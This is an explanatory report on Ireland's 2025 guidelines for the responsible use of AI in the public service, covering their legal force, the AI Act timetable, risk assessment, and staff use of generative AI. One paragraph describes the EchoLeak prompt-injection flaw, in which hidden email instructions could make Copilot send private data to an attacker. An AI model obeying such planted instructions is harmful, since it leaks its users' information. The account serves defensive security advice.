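# Ireland's guidelines for the responsible use of AI in the public service

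## Where the guidelines come from and what force they have

The *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Service* are the Irish government's main advice to public bodies on choosing, buying, building and running AI systems. The Department of Public Expenditure, which oversees public service reform and state spending, launched them on 8 May 2025, replacing a much shorter interim text from January 2024. They are meant for the whole public service, including civil servants in government departments and state agencies, and staff in education, healthcare and justice (The Journal, *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*, 2025). The document is 84 pages long (Pinsent Masons, *Irish government publishes new AI guidelines for public sector workers*). It contains seven principles, a decision framework for judging whether AI is the right answer to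 a need, a planning template called the Responsible AI Canvas, and guidance for each stage of a system's life.

None of this is legislation. To know what it is obliged to do, a public body must distinguish between the law, an instruction from the cabinet and the Department's advice, which share much of the same vocabulary but differ greatly in force.

### From the 2021 strategy to the 2025 guidelines

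Ireland's first national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, came out in July 2021. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's 2024 update, *Ireland's National AI Strategy*, says the government hoped AI would raise productivity, help with social problems and improve public services. The government aimed to achieve better outcomes in the public service by adopting AI, and promised a governance framework to guard against risk and support public trust. The guidelines take from the strategy the aims of increasing the use of AI in public services and building public trust in it.

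A Working Group on Trustworthy AI Principles and Guidelines, co-chaired by the Department and the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, drafted the guidelines. Twelve departments and state bodies were represented, according to a ministerial statement in the records of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. They included the departments of Health, Justice, Social Protection and Education, the Defence Forces and the state's central procurement office. The group also had three outside experts: Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Patricia Scanlon, then the government's AI Ambassador. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was due to join shortly. Neither the Data Protection Commission nor the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission was on the list, although a careless public-sector system is most likely to break the laws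 that fall within their remits.

On 9 January 2024 the cabinet approved the interim guidelines. More significantly, it also instructed that every AI tool in the public service should meet seven requirements for ethical AI, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government commits to using trustworthy AI in the Public Service* (2024). EU negotiators had just agreed on the AI Act, and Simon Coveney, then enterprise minister, presented the interim guidelines as a way for public bodies to prepare for it.

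The Government of Ireland's *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* (2024), which is no longer suitable for use, was about ten pages long. Its firmest passage made the user of a system, not the developer, responsible for ensuring that it was trustworthy, whether the public body had built the system or bought it. The user could not delegate that duty. In high-risk contexts, a human had to make the final decision. The text offered little on method beyond referring readers to a European checklist and to the AI Advisory Council, a panel of independent experts that advises the government. Its list of high-risk uses came from a draft of the AI Act that was still under negotiation. It also told bodies that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires them to seek permission before they use personal data, which is wrong as a general statement because consent is only one of six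 legal grounds for using it.

In the 2024 update of the national strategy, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment acknowledged that more was needed and said that detailed guidelines, fully reflecting the AI Act, were in development. It listed their publication as an action for the Department of Public Expenditure. By then, about 500 public servants had been offered targeted AI training. The update's cover is dated October 2024, but *Digital and AI Strategy*, from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, says the update was published in November.

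The full guidelines followed six months later. Their stated purpose, according to the Department of Public Expenditure's *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI* (2025), is to "actively empower" public servants to use AI while keeping a human in the process. The Institute of Public Administration, which trains public servants, was to provide a tutorial and in-person courses on the guidelines. The broadcaster RTÉ's report, *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service*, led with the advice against free chatbots. Unions broadly welcomed the guidelines but worried about jobs.

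The file now in circulation may differ from the one that ministers launched. An entry in a research repository at a Colombian university, Universidad de los Andes' *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service*, links to an official file with 18 September 2025 in its name and records "4 updates". The official page, the Government of Ireland's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of AI in the Public Service*, at first offered only an English file and later added an Irish translation. The Department also changed its name during 2025. Either change could explain a new file with the same substance, but the official page has no version history, so readers can't tell from it whether any of the advice changed. Anyone who relies on the guidelines in an audit or a complaint should give the date of the file.

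### The seven principles

The principles come from Brussels. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018, drew them up as voluntary guidance for anyone who develops or uses AI. In 2024 the Irish cabinet took over the whole list and made compliance with it an instruction. The working group's summary, in the annex to the interim guidelines, comes down to this:

- Human agency and oversight: the system helps people to make informed decisions, and a person can supervise it.
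- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, its results are reproducible, and there is a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the body protects personal data and looks after the quality and integrity of its data and who has access to them.
- Transparency: people know when they are dealing with an AI system, learn what it can and cannot do, and can get an explanation of its decisions in terms that suit them.
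- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and those with a stake in it take part throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, future generations included, and is environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine its algorithms, data and design, and people have a way to seek redress.

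Some of these principles are much easier to test a system against than others. A public body can measure accuracy or check whether a website tells visitors that they are talking to a chatbot, but benefit to future generations is very hard to audit. The expert group tried to make such principles somewhat easier to test with its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, the checklist that the interim guidelines referred to. Privacy and non-discrimination have more force than the rest because Irish and European law already covers much of what they require, and regulators or tribunals can enforce that law.

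### What binds a public body and what only advises it

The EU AI Act binds public bodies directly. Because it is an EU regulation, its duties were part of Irish law before the Irish parliament acted, as Lynch and Davis (2026) explained to members of parliament in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. A public body that buys a system is normally a deployer, but it can be both provider and deployer if it builds its own.

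Older laws apply whether or not a system counts as risky under the AI Act. The GDPR gives people rights when a body makes a purely automated decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects, and it requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing. The Data Protection Commission enforces it. The Employment Equality Acts and the Equal Status Acts prohibit discrimination on nine grounds. Neither mentions AI, but Morrisey and Lydon (2026), two lawyers at the firm Maples Group, point out in their survey *Ireland* that both cover discrimination by a machine as well as by a person. Enforcement of these Acts depends mostly on claims by people who have lost out, and it is hard for them to bring a claim if they don't know that an algorithm played a part.

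Public bodies also have a statutory duty on equality and human rights, under section 42 of the 2014 act that created the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC). IHREC's Irish-language guide to the duty is *Dualgas na hEarnála Poiblí um Chomhionannas agus Cearta an Duine* (2022). If a body neglects the duty, IHREC can invite it to review its work and draw up an action plan.

The cabinet's instruction of January 2024 is a government decision, not a statute, and its wording has changed between documents. In the announcement, the government "instructed" that tools "should" comply. The interim guidelines described the same decision as a "commitment" that they "must" comply, and the strategy update described it as a commitment that they "will". An instruction places the duty on public bodies, while a commitment places it on the government itself. Neither the announcement nor the interim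 guidelines named an inspector, a deadline or a penalty. The closest thing to a check was internal, as senior managers were to sign off ethics tests for each system.

The 2025 guidelines have less force still. Morrisey and Lydon class them with voluntary standards, and the Universidad de los Andes repository records them as in force but not mandatory. The NCSC's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), itself expressly advisory, gives them more weight. It calls them the overarching framework for AI in the public service, refers to levels of oversight "mandated" by them, and asks whether a project team has completed the decision framework and the Canvas and formally recorded its conclusion. A body that skips the Canvas breaks no law, but it will struggle to show how it met the seven principles, which the cabinet did instruct public bodies to follow.

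### The AI Act's timetable and who enforces it

The AI Act applies in stages, and the stage that matters most to public bodies, the duties for high-risk uses, has been delayed. These uses include deciding who gets public benefits, along with many uses in education, recruitment, policing, migration and the courts. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed them. Morrisey and Lydon describe the new start as linked to the availability of technical standards, with final dates by which the duties apply regardless.

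| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring; duty on providers and deployers to ensure staff have enough AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for member states to designate authorities and legislate for penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for example for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty on providers to mark AI-generated content |
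| 2 December 2027 at the latest | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act |
| 2 August 2028 at the latest | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

The 2025 dates come from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. The dates for transparency and marking come from the *AI Act Round-Up* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

The delay makes the guidelines more important. A public body that uses AI to help decide on benefits must already obey data protection and equality law, but the Act's requirements on human oversight, accuracy and training data will not apply until the high-risk duties begin. Until then, the seven principles and the Department's advice make up most of the AI-specific standards for such a system. A 2025 copy of the guidelines predates the delay, so readers should check any date it gives for high-risk duties against the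 table.

Ireland has now passed the law it needed to enforce the European duties on AI providers and deployers. The Irish act adds no duties of its own for them. The government published the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 June 2026, and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July. Parliament made no amendments, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) called somewhat unusual. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the act into operation on 31 July, except for two paragraphs of one definition. The government planned further legislation for the autumn to take account of the Digital Omnibus.

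Existing regulators enforce the AI Act, each in its own sector. In 2025 the government designated fifteen authorities, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies*. It had earlier named nine public bodies to protect fundamental rights. Authorised officers can inspect premises and demand records. The regulators can prohibit a product, order a body to correct a breach, or seek a fine, which an independent adjudicator considers and the High Court must confirm. A fundamental rights body can ask for technical testing of a high-risk system. LexBlog reported that the February 2026 outline of the bill had a special cap on fines for public bodies. Section 105 of the finished act governs the amounts.

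The AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann) is a new statutory body that coordinates the regulators, gives them access to expertise and serves as the public's point of contact on the AI Act. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) announced Paul Byrne, previously an executive director at the Medical Council, as the Office's first chief executive. Section 9 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) lists the Office's functions, which do not include checking whether public bodies follow the guidelines.

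### The 2026 strategy

In February 2026 the government made its AI strategy part of *Digital Ireland*, a wider plan from the Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister) that runs to 2030. The plan aims for all key public services to be digital by then, and for people to use 90% of them online. The government intends to use AI to help meet these targets, for instance through automatic form-filling and reminders in a state digital wallet.

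Several of the promises address a lack of expertise. An AI Advisory Unit, separate from both the AI Advisory Council and the AI Office, is to give departments and other public bodies technical help with using AI. Research Ireland, the state research funder, is to run a National AI Fellowship Programme that places AI researchers in public bodies. The government also promised central tools and models for departments to share, and said it would encourage all public servants to take AI training during 2026.

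The strategy presents the 2025 guidelines as ethical groundwork, in the form of clear guidance and toolkits, that the government considers a prerequisite for lasting adoption of AI. That passage does not make the guidelines compulsory or set a measure of their use, such as the share of projects with a completed Canvas. The government accepts that AI in public services needs "clear guidance and assurance mechanisms", and then names a risk assessment by the NCSC as the mechanism. The NCSC published that assessment with its security guidelines on 30 June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026). The assessment is about cyber security, so public bodies are left to judge their own records on fairness, explanation and redress.

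## How a public body assesses, plans and runs an AI system

A project team works through the 2025 guidelines in three stages. It uses the decision framework while AI is still a proposal, fills in the Responsible AI Canvas when it plans the system, and follows the AI lifecycle guidance until the body stops using the system. The interim guidelines contained a risk test and a few pages of safeguards but did not set out stages. Some of those safeguards are still worth knowing because they are plain enough for an auditor to check.

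### Deciding whether to use AI

A team first has to consider whether it needs AI at all. The Department treats an AI proposal like any other business case, in which "the starting option should be do nothing", as Sheehan reported in *Public service Guidelines on the use of AI focus on innovation* (2025). Part of the reason is that new technology tends to cost early adopters more and get cheaper as suppliers enter the market, so a team has to justify buying now as well as buying at all. If it still wants to go ahead, it compares building a system, buying one and using a free one, and considers speed, implementation and compatibility. The Department advises against free generative AI tools, which limits the free option.

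The Department also wants bodies to evaluate a running system against the status quo. A team can only do this if it has first measured how long staff took over a case under the old process and how often they got it wrong. Those figures are hard to reconstruct once staff have stopped working the old way.

The Department's list of suitable tasks doesn't narrow the choice much. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence already in use in many parts of public service* (2025) reports that it includes sorting data, spotting anomalies, and using past behaviour to predict outcomes and inform decisions. RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* adds disease diagnosis. A task's inclusion on the list is not evidence that AI will do a particular job well. The interim guidelines gave even less guidance on choosing tasks, with four broad types of use (efficiency, diagnosis, instruction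 and creation) and advice to think critically about possible harm.

This step should produce a business case that covers the option of doing nothing. A body that follows the NCSC's advice will also formally record the team's conclusions from the decision framework.

### Judging the risk

The team next works out how risky the proposed use is. Sheehan reports that the 2025 guidelines set out four levels, similar to those of the AI Act: unacceptable risk, where the law prohibits the system; high risk; limited risk, where the concern is transparency, as with a chatbot; and no risk. Even a system with no particular risk under the AI Act may process personal data or treat one group of people worse than another, and then data protection and equality law apply.

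In the interim guidelines, the Government of Ireland had offered two ways to recognise a high-risk use. One was a broad test: a use was likely to be high-risk if the system's output could affect fundamental rights or well-being, which included job quality, education and social interactions. The other was a list from the draft AI Act:

- biometric identification
- safety components of critical infrastructure
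- education and training, especially admission and the assessment of students
- recruitment and the management of workers
- access to essential private services, public services and benefits
- risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance
- law enforcement, including predictions of reoffending, emotion recognition, profiling and judgements on the reliability of evidence
- migration, asylum and border control
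- the administration of justice and democratic processes

This list follows the draft Act and is now too out of date to use for classifying a system. The final Act bans some uses that the draft called high-risk, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It also exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk category if they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't profile people. The broad test is still more useful than the list because it makes a team think about what happens to people when the system is wrong. But it is too wide to settle a legal question, since even software that draws up staff rotas could affect job quality.

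The interim guidelines told public bodies to get expert guidance for a high-risk use and gave the AI Advisory Council's secretariat as the contact. Whoever classifies the use should write down the reasons, because the classification can change if staff later use the system differently. For example, a tool that a body bought to sort applications by topic may need a different classification if staff start using its output to refuse applications.

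### Planning and the Responsible AI Canvas

The team uses the Canvas to test the proposed system against the seven principles. The Department illustrates the principles with short cases, which Sheehan summarises. These cases show roughly what a team has to settle by this point.

The first case is a system that screens applications for basic eligibility. The Department accepts that the system would save work but insists that someone in the organisation "must remain accountable for each component of the AI lifecycle". In another case, which concerns personal data, the body has to involve its data protection officer, complete a data protection impact assessment, and have a contingency plan that it can start at short notice if the system performs badly. A government department introducing a system must check its dataset for unfair bias. Teams also have to consider whether attackers could change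 the system's decisions or shut it down, and whether it could harm the environment or people's physical or mental health.

The names and documents matter more than the template. A team can fill in a Canvas with only good intentions, but an impact assessment has to describe actual data and risks, and a contingency plan has to identify the staff who will take over the work. The interim guidelines had no Canvas, but they told public bodies to include ethical considerations in the requirement specification, the document that states what a system must do, and to involve subject experts in the design.

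The team also needs a legal basis for using personal data, which need not be the "permission" that the interim guidelines demanded. In the Government of Ireland's *Privacy Notice* for an online grants system, the department in charge relies on Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which covers tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority, together with section 38(1)(b) of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018. It does not rely on consent, which would be a weak basis because people must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and an applicant who needs a grant is hardly free to refuse the body that awards it. A team should identify the legal power behind the service and state it in the privacy notice. If the system handles health data or other specially protected data, the team needs a further ground under Article 9.

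### Who answers for a system the body has bought

The interim guidelines held the user alone responsible, even for a system it had bought. The AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. The provider has to manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, write the technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. None of these duties applies yet.

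The interim rule still makes sense for a public body's dealings with the public. When someone loses a benefit, the body can't send that person to its software supplier. But the rule is a poor guide to procurement. A body that believes every duty is its own may not think to demand the supplier's documentation and test results, which it needs to do its own part properly. The interim guidelines did require suppliers to confirm that their data complied with the GDPR and infringed nobody's intellectual property, but a confirmation is much weaker than evidence. A body should also be careful about altering what it buys, because it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose to a high-risk one.

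### Two tools that the guidelines probably do not contain

The 2025 guidelines probably do not include an AI register or algorithmic impact assessments, although OneCore's short web article *New Generative AI Guidelines In Ireland* says they do. The Government of Ireland's official page for the guidelines lists the principles, the decision framework, the Canvas and the lifecycle guidance, but neither of these tools. William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes 85 recommendations* reports that a parliamentary committee was still recommending a central public register in December 2025, which would be odd if public bodies already had one. The guidelines do call for a data protection impact assessment, but a team need not delay its work to look for a separate algorithmic form.

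### Building, testing and running the system

The AI lifecycle guidance covers a system's whole life. The Universidad de los Andes repository, which uses its own list of stages, records the guidelines as covering planning and design, data collection, development and validation, use and monitoring, evaluation, and the end of use. The NCSC also arranged its 2026 security guidelines by stage, so a team can consult both documents at each stage.

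When the team collects data, it has to look for unfair bias and reduce it as far as possible. The interim guidelines traced bias to the dataset, the programmer, the user or all three, and recommended consulting a diverse range of people to find it. They also suggested that AI could reduce human bias if a public body removed details that trigger it. This works only up to a point, because a system that no longer sees an applicant's ethnicity can often infer it from an address or a surname.

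The interim guidelines required public bodies to test AI systems before using them. A body that built its own system had to test it for accuracy and bias in realistic conditions, with data that reflected the diversity of the people who would use the service. A body that bought a system had to evaluate it before introducing it. Senior managers had to sign off "ethics test cases". The government didn't define the term, but in software a test case is a fixed input with an expected result. For a grants system, a team could submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's age and require the same result for both. A signed set of such tests is one of the most useful records a body can keep, because an outsider can run them again.

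Human oversight is the main safeguard once the system is in use. RTÉ calls it one of the central recommendations of the 2025 guidelines. The interim guidelines required it in every process that used an AI tool, and in high-risk contexts they said "a human must make the final decision". Staff had to understand the system well enough to tell whether its results were as expected. The user manual had to set out the ethical considerations and give a named person or an email address for ethical concerns.

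The final-decision rule requires a person to decide, but the government set no conditions on the time, information or authority that person should have. The law is stricter. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a public body whose staff approve whatever the system recommends may be making automated decisions, even if its written procedures assign those decisions to staff.

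The last tasks are evaluation and withdrawal. According to Sheehan, the Department wants evaluations to compare the system with what went before, improve the service, inform later projects and account for the public money spent. The comparison may show that the old process was better, but the body can only go back to it if some staff still know how to do the work. This is a good reason to keep the contingency plan up to date after launch.

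### SmartText: a system that looks for data breaches

The Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine has run a system called SmartText since about 2021. Farmers and their agents upload documents to support applications for farm payments, and some of these contain medical details, birth certificates or legal papers. Farmers often failed to mark such documents as sensitive. Agents, some of whom act for dozens of farmers, sometimes uploaded a document to the wrong application. As a result, staff and other farmers could see private information, according to *Ireland builds intelligent text analysis solution to protect farmers’ data* by Red Hat, which supplied the underlying software.

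The agriculture department's earlier system could not search inside documents. SmartText reads typed and handwritten text from scans and looks for signs of sensitive content, such as references to children or medical conditions, credit card numbers, and the herd numbers that identify individual farmers. When it finds a possible breach, it isolates the document, and only authorised staff can open it and send it to the right place, according to *Automating Compliance and Security in Agriculture with Smart Text* by Version 1, the project's contractor. The department hosts SmartText in its own data centre and has extended it to more than 60 other schemes.

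Accounts differ on what the system is for. At the launch of the 2025 guidelines, the Department of Public Expenditure described an agricultural system in development that would detect errors in grant applications and shorten processing times. RTÉ repeated that description but also quoted Catherine Dempsey, the agriculture department's head of data management and analytics, who spoke about data breaches instead.

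Dempsey told RTÉ that the AI system in use there prevents potential data breaches, and that finding and isolating one now takes minutes or seconds instead of the weeks it could once take. The agriculture minister described SmartText's purpose the same way in a November 2023 parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2023), as did a later minister, Martin Heydon, in Agriland's *What is artificial intelligence being used for at the DAFM?*. SmartText therefore looks for data breaches, so the "errors" may be misfiled documents, or the launch statement may refer to a different system.

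Red Hat's figure of 30,000 to 40,000 a year is for documents, not applications. In a 2021 press release, Red Hat put the number of applications at more than 130,000.

SmartText is a fairly forgiving use of AI. A false alarm delays a document until someone checks it, while a missed breach leaves the farmer as exposed as before. Both companies say the system greatly reduces breaches, but they sell the technology and give neither before-and-after counts nor a false-alarm rate. The Department now asks for this kind of comparison with the status quo. Heydon also described a use that affects people's income more directly, in which AI helps determine from satellite data which land is eligible for payments. He said all the department's uses of AI are subject to human review.

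### An invented example: 80 wrong flags

In a hypothetical case, a public body uses AI to screen 10,000 grant applications, and the system flags 800 for refusal. Of these 800 applicants, 720 are ineligible and 80 are eligible. A member of staff reviews each flagged application and makes the final decision. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 200 hours.

Because nine in ten flags are right, reviewers may come to trust them. If they accept 90% of the wrong ones, the body can still truthfully say that a human made every decision, but 72 applicants are wrongly refused. Reviewers save the other 8 wrongly flagged applicants, which works out to 25 hours of review for every person saved.

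Although 10% of the system's flags were wrong, its statistics would also look reassuring. Only 0.8% of all applications received a wrong flag. If reviewers upheld all the correct flags, they overruled the system on about 1% of applications, which a manager could mistake for proof that it was 99% right.

Several steps in the guidelines give the body a chance to catch this:

| Step | What the body should do |
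|---|---|
| Decision framework | Count wrongful refusals under the old process; 72 is an improvement on 150 but not on 30 |
| Risk assessment | Treat refusal as a serious effect on people, and check whether the grant is a benefit covered by the AI Act's high-risk list |
| Canvas | Name who answers for wrongful refusals, and consider using AI only to speed up approvals |
| Testing | Run the system on past applications with known correct results and count the eligible people it flags |
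| Human oversight | Have reviewers assess the application before they see the flag, and give them authority to overrule it |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Check the reviewers' decisions as well as the system's |

Testing should also show which applicants the system wrongly flags. Suppose 1,000 applicants write by hand and receive 40 of the 80 wrong flags. The system wrongly flags 4% of them, against about 0.4% of everyone else. If most of these 1,000 applicants are elderly, the body may be discriminating on grounds of age, even though the system never used age.

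To monitor the system, the body could give 100 randomly chosen flagged applications to staff who don't know what the system recommended. This would take 25 hours, and the staff should find about ten eligible applicants, while the original reviewers would have found about one. With a gap that large, the body should start its contingency plan and reopen the refusals. It can only reopen them if it recorded which refusals began with a flag.

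## What staff may do with generative AI

Most public servants are more likely to wonder whether they may paste a report into an AI chat window than to fill in a Canvas. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. The Department describes acceptable tasks and the NCSC advises on security, but each public body decides which tools its staff may use.

### Permitted tasks and the checks on them

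The 2025 guidelines accept a wide range of office work. The examples that The Journal lists include:

- summaries of long documents, and draft reports that pick out the main data and points
- translations of government publications
- videos and infographics for public awareness campaigns

An official can't treat this list as personal permission. In *GenAI in the public sector*, Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, quotes page 39 of the guidelines, which recommends that public bodies restrict access to generative AI by default and allow it only for an approved business case. Before any staff use it, the body should have assessed the risks, written a usage policy and taught staff to use the tools safely. The Department took this passage from the NCSC's 2023 advice. The passage fits awkwardly with the guidelines' stated aim of empowering public servants to use AI, and IT managers could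 cite the document to support either restricting or encouraging its use.

Staff must also check all AI output for accuracy, copyright infringement and bias, and any computer code for bugs and security flaws, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023). According to eolas Magazine's *Government survey* of departments in May 2025, staff at the enterprise department remain fully responsible for whatever they produce with AI, and must tell anyone who reviews or approves a document that they used it and have checked the sources. This rule is sensible because a reviewer who knows that a chatbot wrote the first draft will look for invented references as well as clumsy sentences. The enterprise minister said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (2025) that several officials review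 the content before publication where appropriate.

The Department also wants public bodies to tell people when AI has generated an output, RTÉ reported. The AI Act's similar duty, in force since August 2026, is narrower for text. A public body must disclose that AI generated a text it publishes on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An official who properly edits an AI draft may therefore have no legal duty to label it, although the Department's advice still suggests labelling it.

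### The advice against free chatbots

The free tools that the Department advises against would include ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to RTÉ. The Department says that these tools lack "suitable management and oversight" and that the companies behind them could use whatever staff type in to train their models. In 2023, the NCSC said that the company that owns a model can see the prompts and will almost certainly train later versions on them, so the information may later appear in an answer to somebody else. The NCSC told staff never to enter personal data, commercially sensitive data, classified information or private government business, and not to use public versions for work at all.

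Chatbots may be trained on what users enter, which is a good reason to keep certain data out of them but doesn't fully justify a ban. An official who asks a free chatbot to explain a published EU regulation reveals very little. However, the NCSC pointed out that a question can itself embarrass a public body. A question about closing a named hospital might do so.

The price of a service also doesn't reliably show how it uses data. Some free services let users opt out of training, and Microsoft includes Copilot Chat in many business subscriptions at no extra charge. According to eolas Magazine, the enterprise department chose Copilot Chat because its data protection terms keep the department's data out of training, while the transport department was testing a free version of Copilot under strict controls. Officials need to know whether their employer has an agreement with the supplier and what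 it covers.

The advice also applies only within the public service. Dublin City Council bars its staff from using free chatbots, but its generative AI rules don't cover elected councillors, who have their own ethical guidelines and have received training on the free tools, according to Dublin Inquirer's *While council staff are barred from using free AI chatbots*.

### What changes with a paid or government-run service

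A paid service gives the public body a contract. According to one interviewee in the Dublin Inquirer, the main difference is that the company claims it will protect the user, and a licence holder can in principle hold the company to account. The body still has to check that the supplier keeps its promise. In an example from the NCSC's 2026 guidelines, a department confirms every month that an update hasn't reset its opt-out from training.

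The contract doesn't make the model accurate, and it doesn't stop the supplier from storing prompts, passing them to its own contractors or losing them in a breach. A paid assistant can also create a risk that a free chatbot doesn't, because a public body may connect it to its files and mailboxes. The NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, which Microsoft has since fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and if Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a user's question, it could send private information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. Such attacks, called prompt injection, work because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions hidden in the material it reads.

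A government-run service removes the outside company's access to the prompts, but the public body has to secure the system itself. The NCSC imagines a large department that builds a chatbot on an open-source model and hosts it on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' queries. The public version answers general questions, and an internal version helps caseworkers find policy. The department has to keep the two apart so that the public can't extract internal guidance, and it keeps live case files and personal data out of both.

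Staff's exchanges with any generative AI service may become public. According to advice from the law firm MHC in Law Society Gazette's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools*, work-related prompts and answers could fall under freedom of information law, even if they are held on a non-official system, when they concern a public body's functions and the body has a legal right to obtain them. MHC's *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information* recommends that public bodies review their IT and records policies. One reason to do so is the NCSC's 2023 advice to switch off chat history or delete it regularly. This limits the damage from a breach, but officials may delete records that somebody is entitled to request.

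### Answers to members of parliament and the media

The National Transport Authority, a state agency, has used a language model to help answer questions from public representatives. The 2025 guidelines present this as a success, with a reported 54% cut in the time taken. Yet in August 2026 government departments said their staff may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate answers to TDs (members of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament) or the media (Hosford, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, 2026).

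The departments' rule dates from 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised public bodies not to use generative AI to respond to parliamentary questions, representations to ministers or queries from the public. The finance minister cited this advice in a written answer in February 2025 and added that the department used no AI tools (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

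The National Transport Authority's own rules are looser. Its *AI Transparency Statement* allows staff to use AI to help prepare public-facing information, but they must review and approve the text and take editorial responsibility for it. The statement doesn't mention answers to public representatives or the 54% figure.

Some local authorities take a similar approach. South Dublin County Council lets staff use AI to help prepare replies to councillors, TDs and the public if an appropriate member of staff approves each reply. The Echo's *‘We do not use ‘AI’ to generate automated responses’* reports that, after the TD Mark Ward told the Dáil that 25 of the council's staff used AI, the council denied generating automated responses but confirmed that staff use a chatbot to help create content.

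The NTA breaks no departmental rule, because the departments' ban covers only their own staff. But the advice behind the ban conflicts with the NTA's practice, at least as written. The NCSC addressed its 2023 guidance to public bodies in general and made no exception for replies that a person has checked. The Department then repeated part of that guidance in the same document that praises the NTA.

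The two are consistent only if "generate" means more than helping an official write. A model that finds earlier answers while an official writes the new one is helping, but if the model writes the whole draft and the official approves it, most people would say that AI generated the answer. A department and an agency could use these different words for much the same practice, so anyone checking compliance should ask who wrote the first draft.

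Stricter rules for departments may be justified because a minister is accountable to the Dáil for what a parliamentary answer says. But ministers often refer questions about day-to-day operations to the agency responsible, so a TD who writes to the transport minister may get a reply from the National Transport Authority, written under that agency's rules.

The 54% figure would be more persuasive with an error rate. A 54% reduction would cut an hour's work to about 28 minutes, but the saving is only real if those 28 minutes include checking the draft.

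Departments are also receiving more parliamentary questions. TDs had asked more than 41,000 by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025 (Burne, 2026, *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*). If AI is behind the rise, as reported, officials are having to answer AI-assisted questions without using AI. The ban may change, because the NCSC plans to revise its AI guidance in light of its 2026 risk assessment.

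### The NCSC's 2026 guidelines

The NCSC based *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* on its risk assessment, which describes what an attacker might target (data, access rights, computer systems, suppliers and the processes behind public services) and how. The assessment focuses particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing text. Agents often have powerful access rights, so an attacker who takes control of one can do more damage than someone who misleads a chatbot.

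The guidelines respond to these risks with seven principles, spread over five stages of a system's life. The NCSC puts most of its advice as questions for a public body to answer:

| Stage | What the NCSC asks for, in general terms |
|---|---|
| Design | Train staff, name an owner, decide which data are out of bounds, and set security requirements before choosing a supplier |
| Development | Record the system's data, models and outside components, check where they came from, and be able to restore a sound version |
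| Deployment | Test against criteria set in advance, including resistance to manipulation, and give trained staff the authority to overrule the system |
| Maintenance | Watch for declining performance and misuse, retest after updates, and keep an incident plan ready |
| End of life | Withdraw access, delete or archive data and models, and get suppliers to confirm deletion |

The interim guidelines had only a short passage on cyber security. The NCSC's questions go into much more detail on AI-specific attacks, the supplier's own suppliers, and what remains after a system is retired. The NCSC's overview page listed as "coming soon" a tool for project teams to track their answers and provide evidence for them.

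In one worked example, a department of about 500 people introduces an assistant that staff open in a browser. It has no access to mailboxes, calendars or shared files, so it works only with what a user types or uploads. The team completes the Department's decision framework and Canvas and a data protection impact assessment, then writes an acceptable use policy. Staff may submit public information and non-sensitive working drafts, but not personal data, case files, or classified or confidential material. They must complete training before getting access, and a small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else does.

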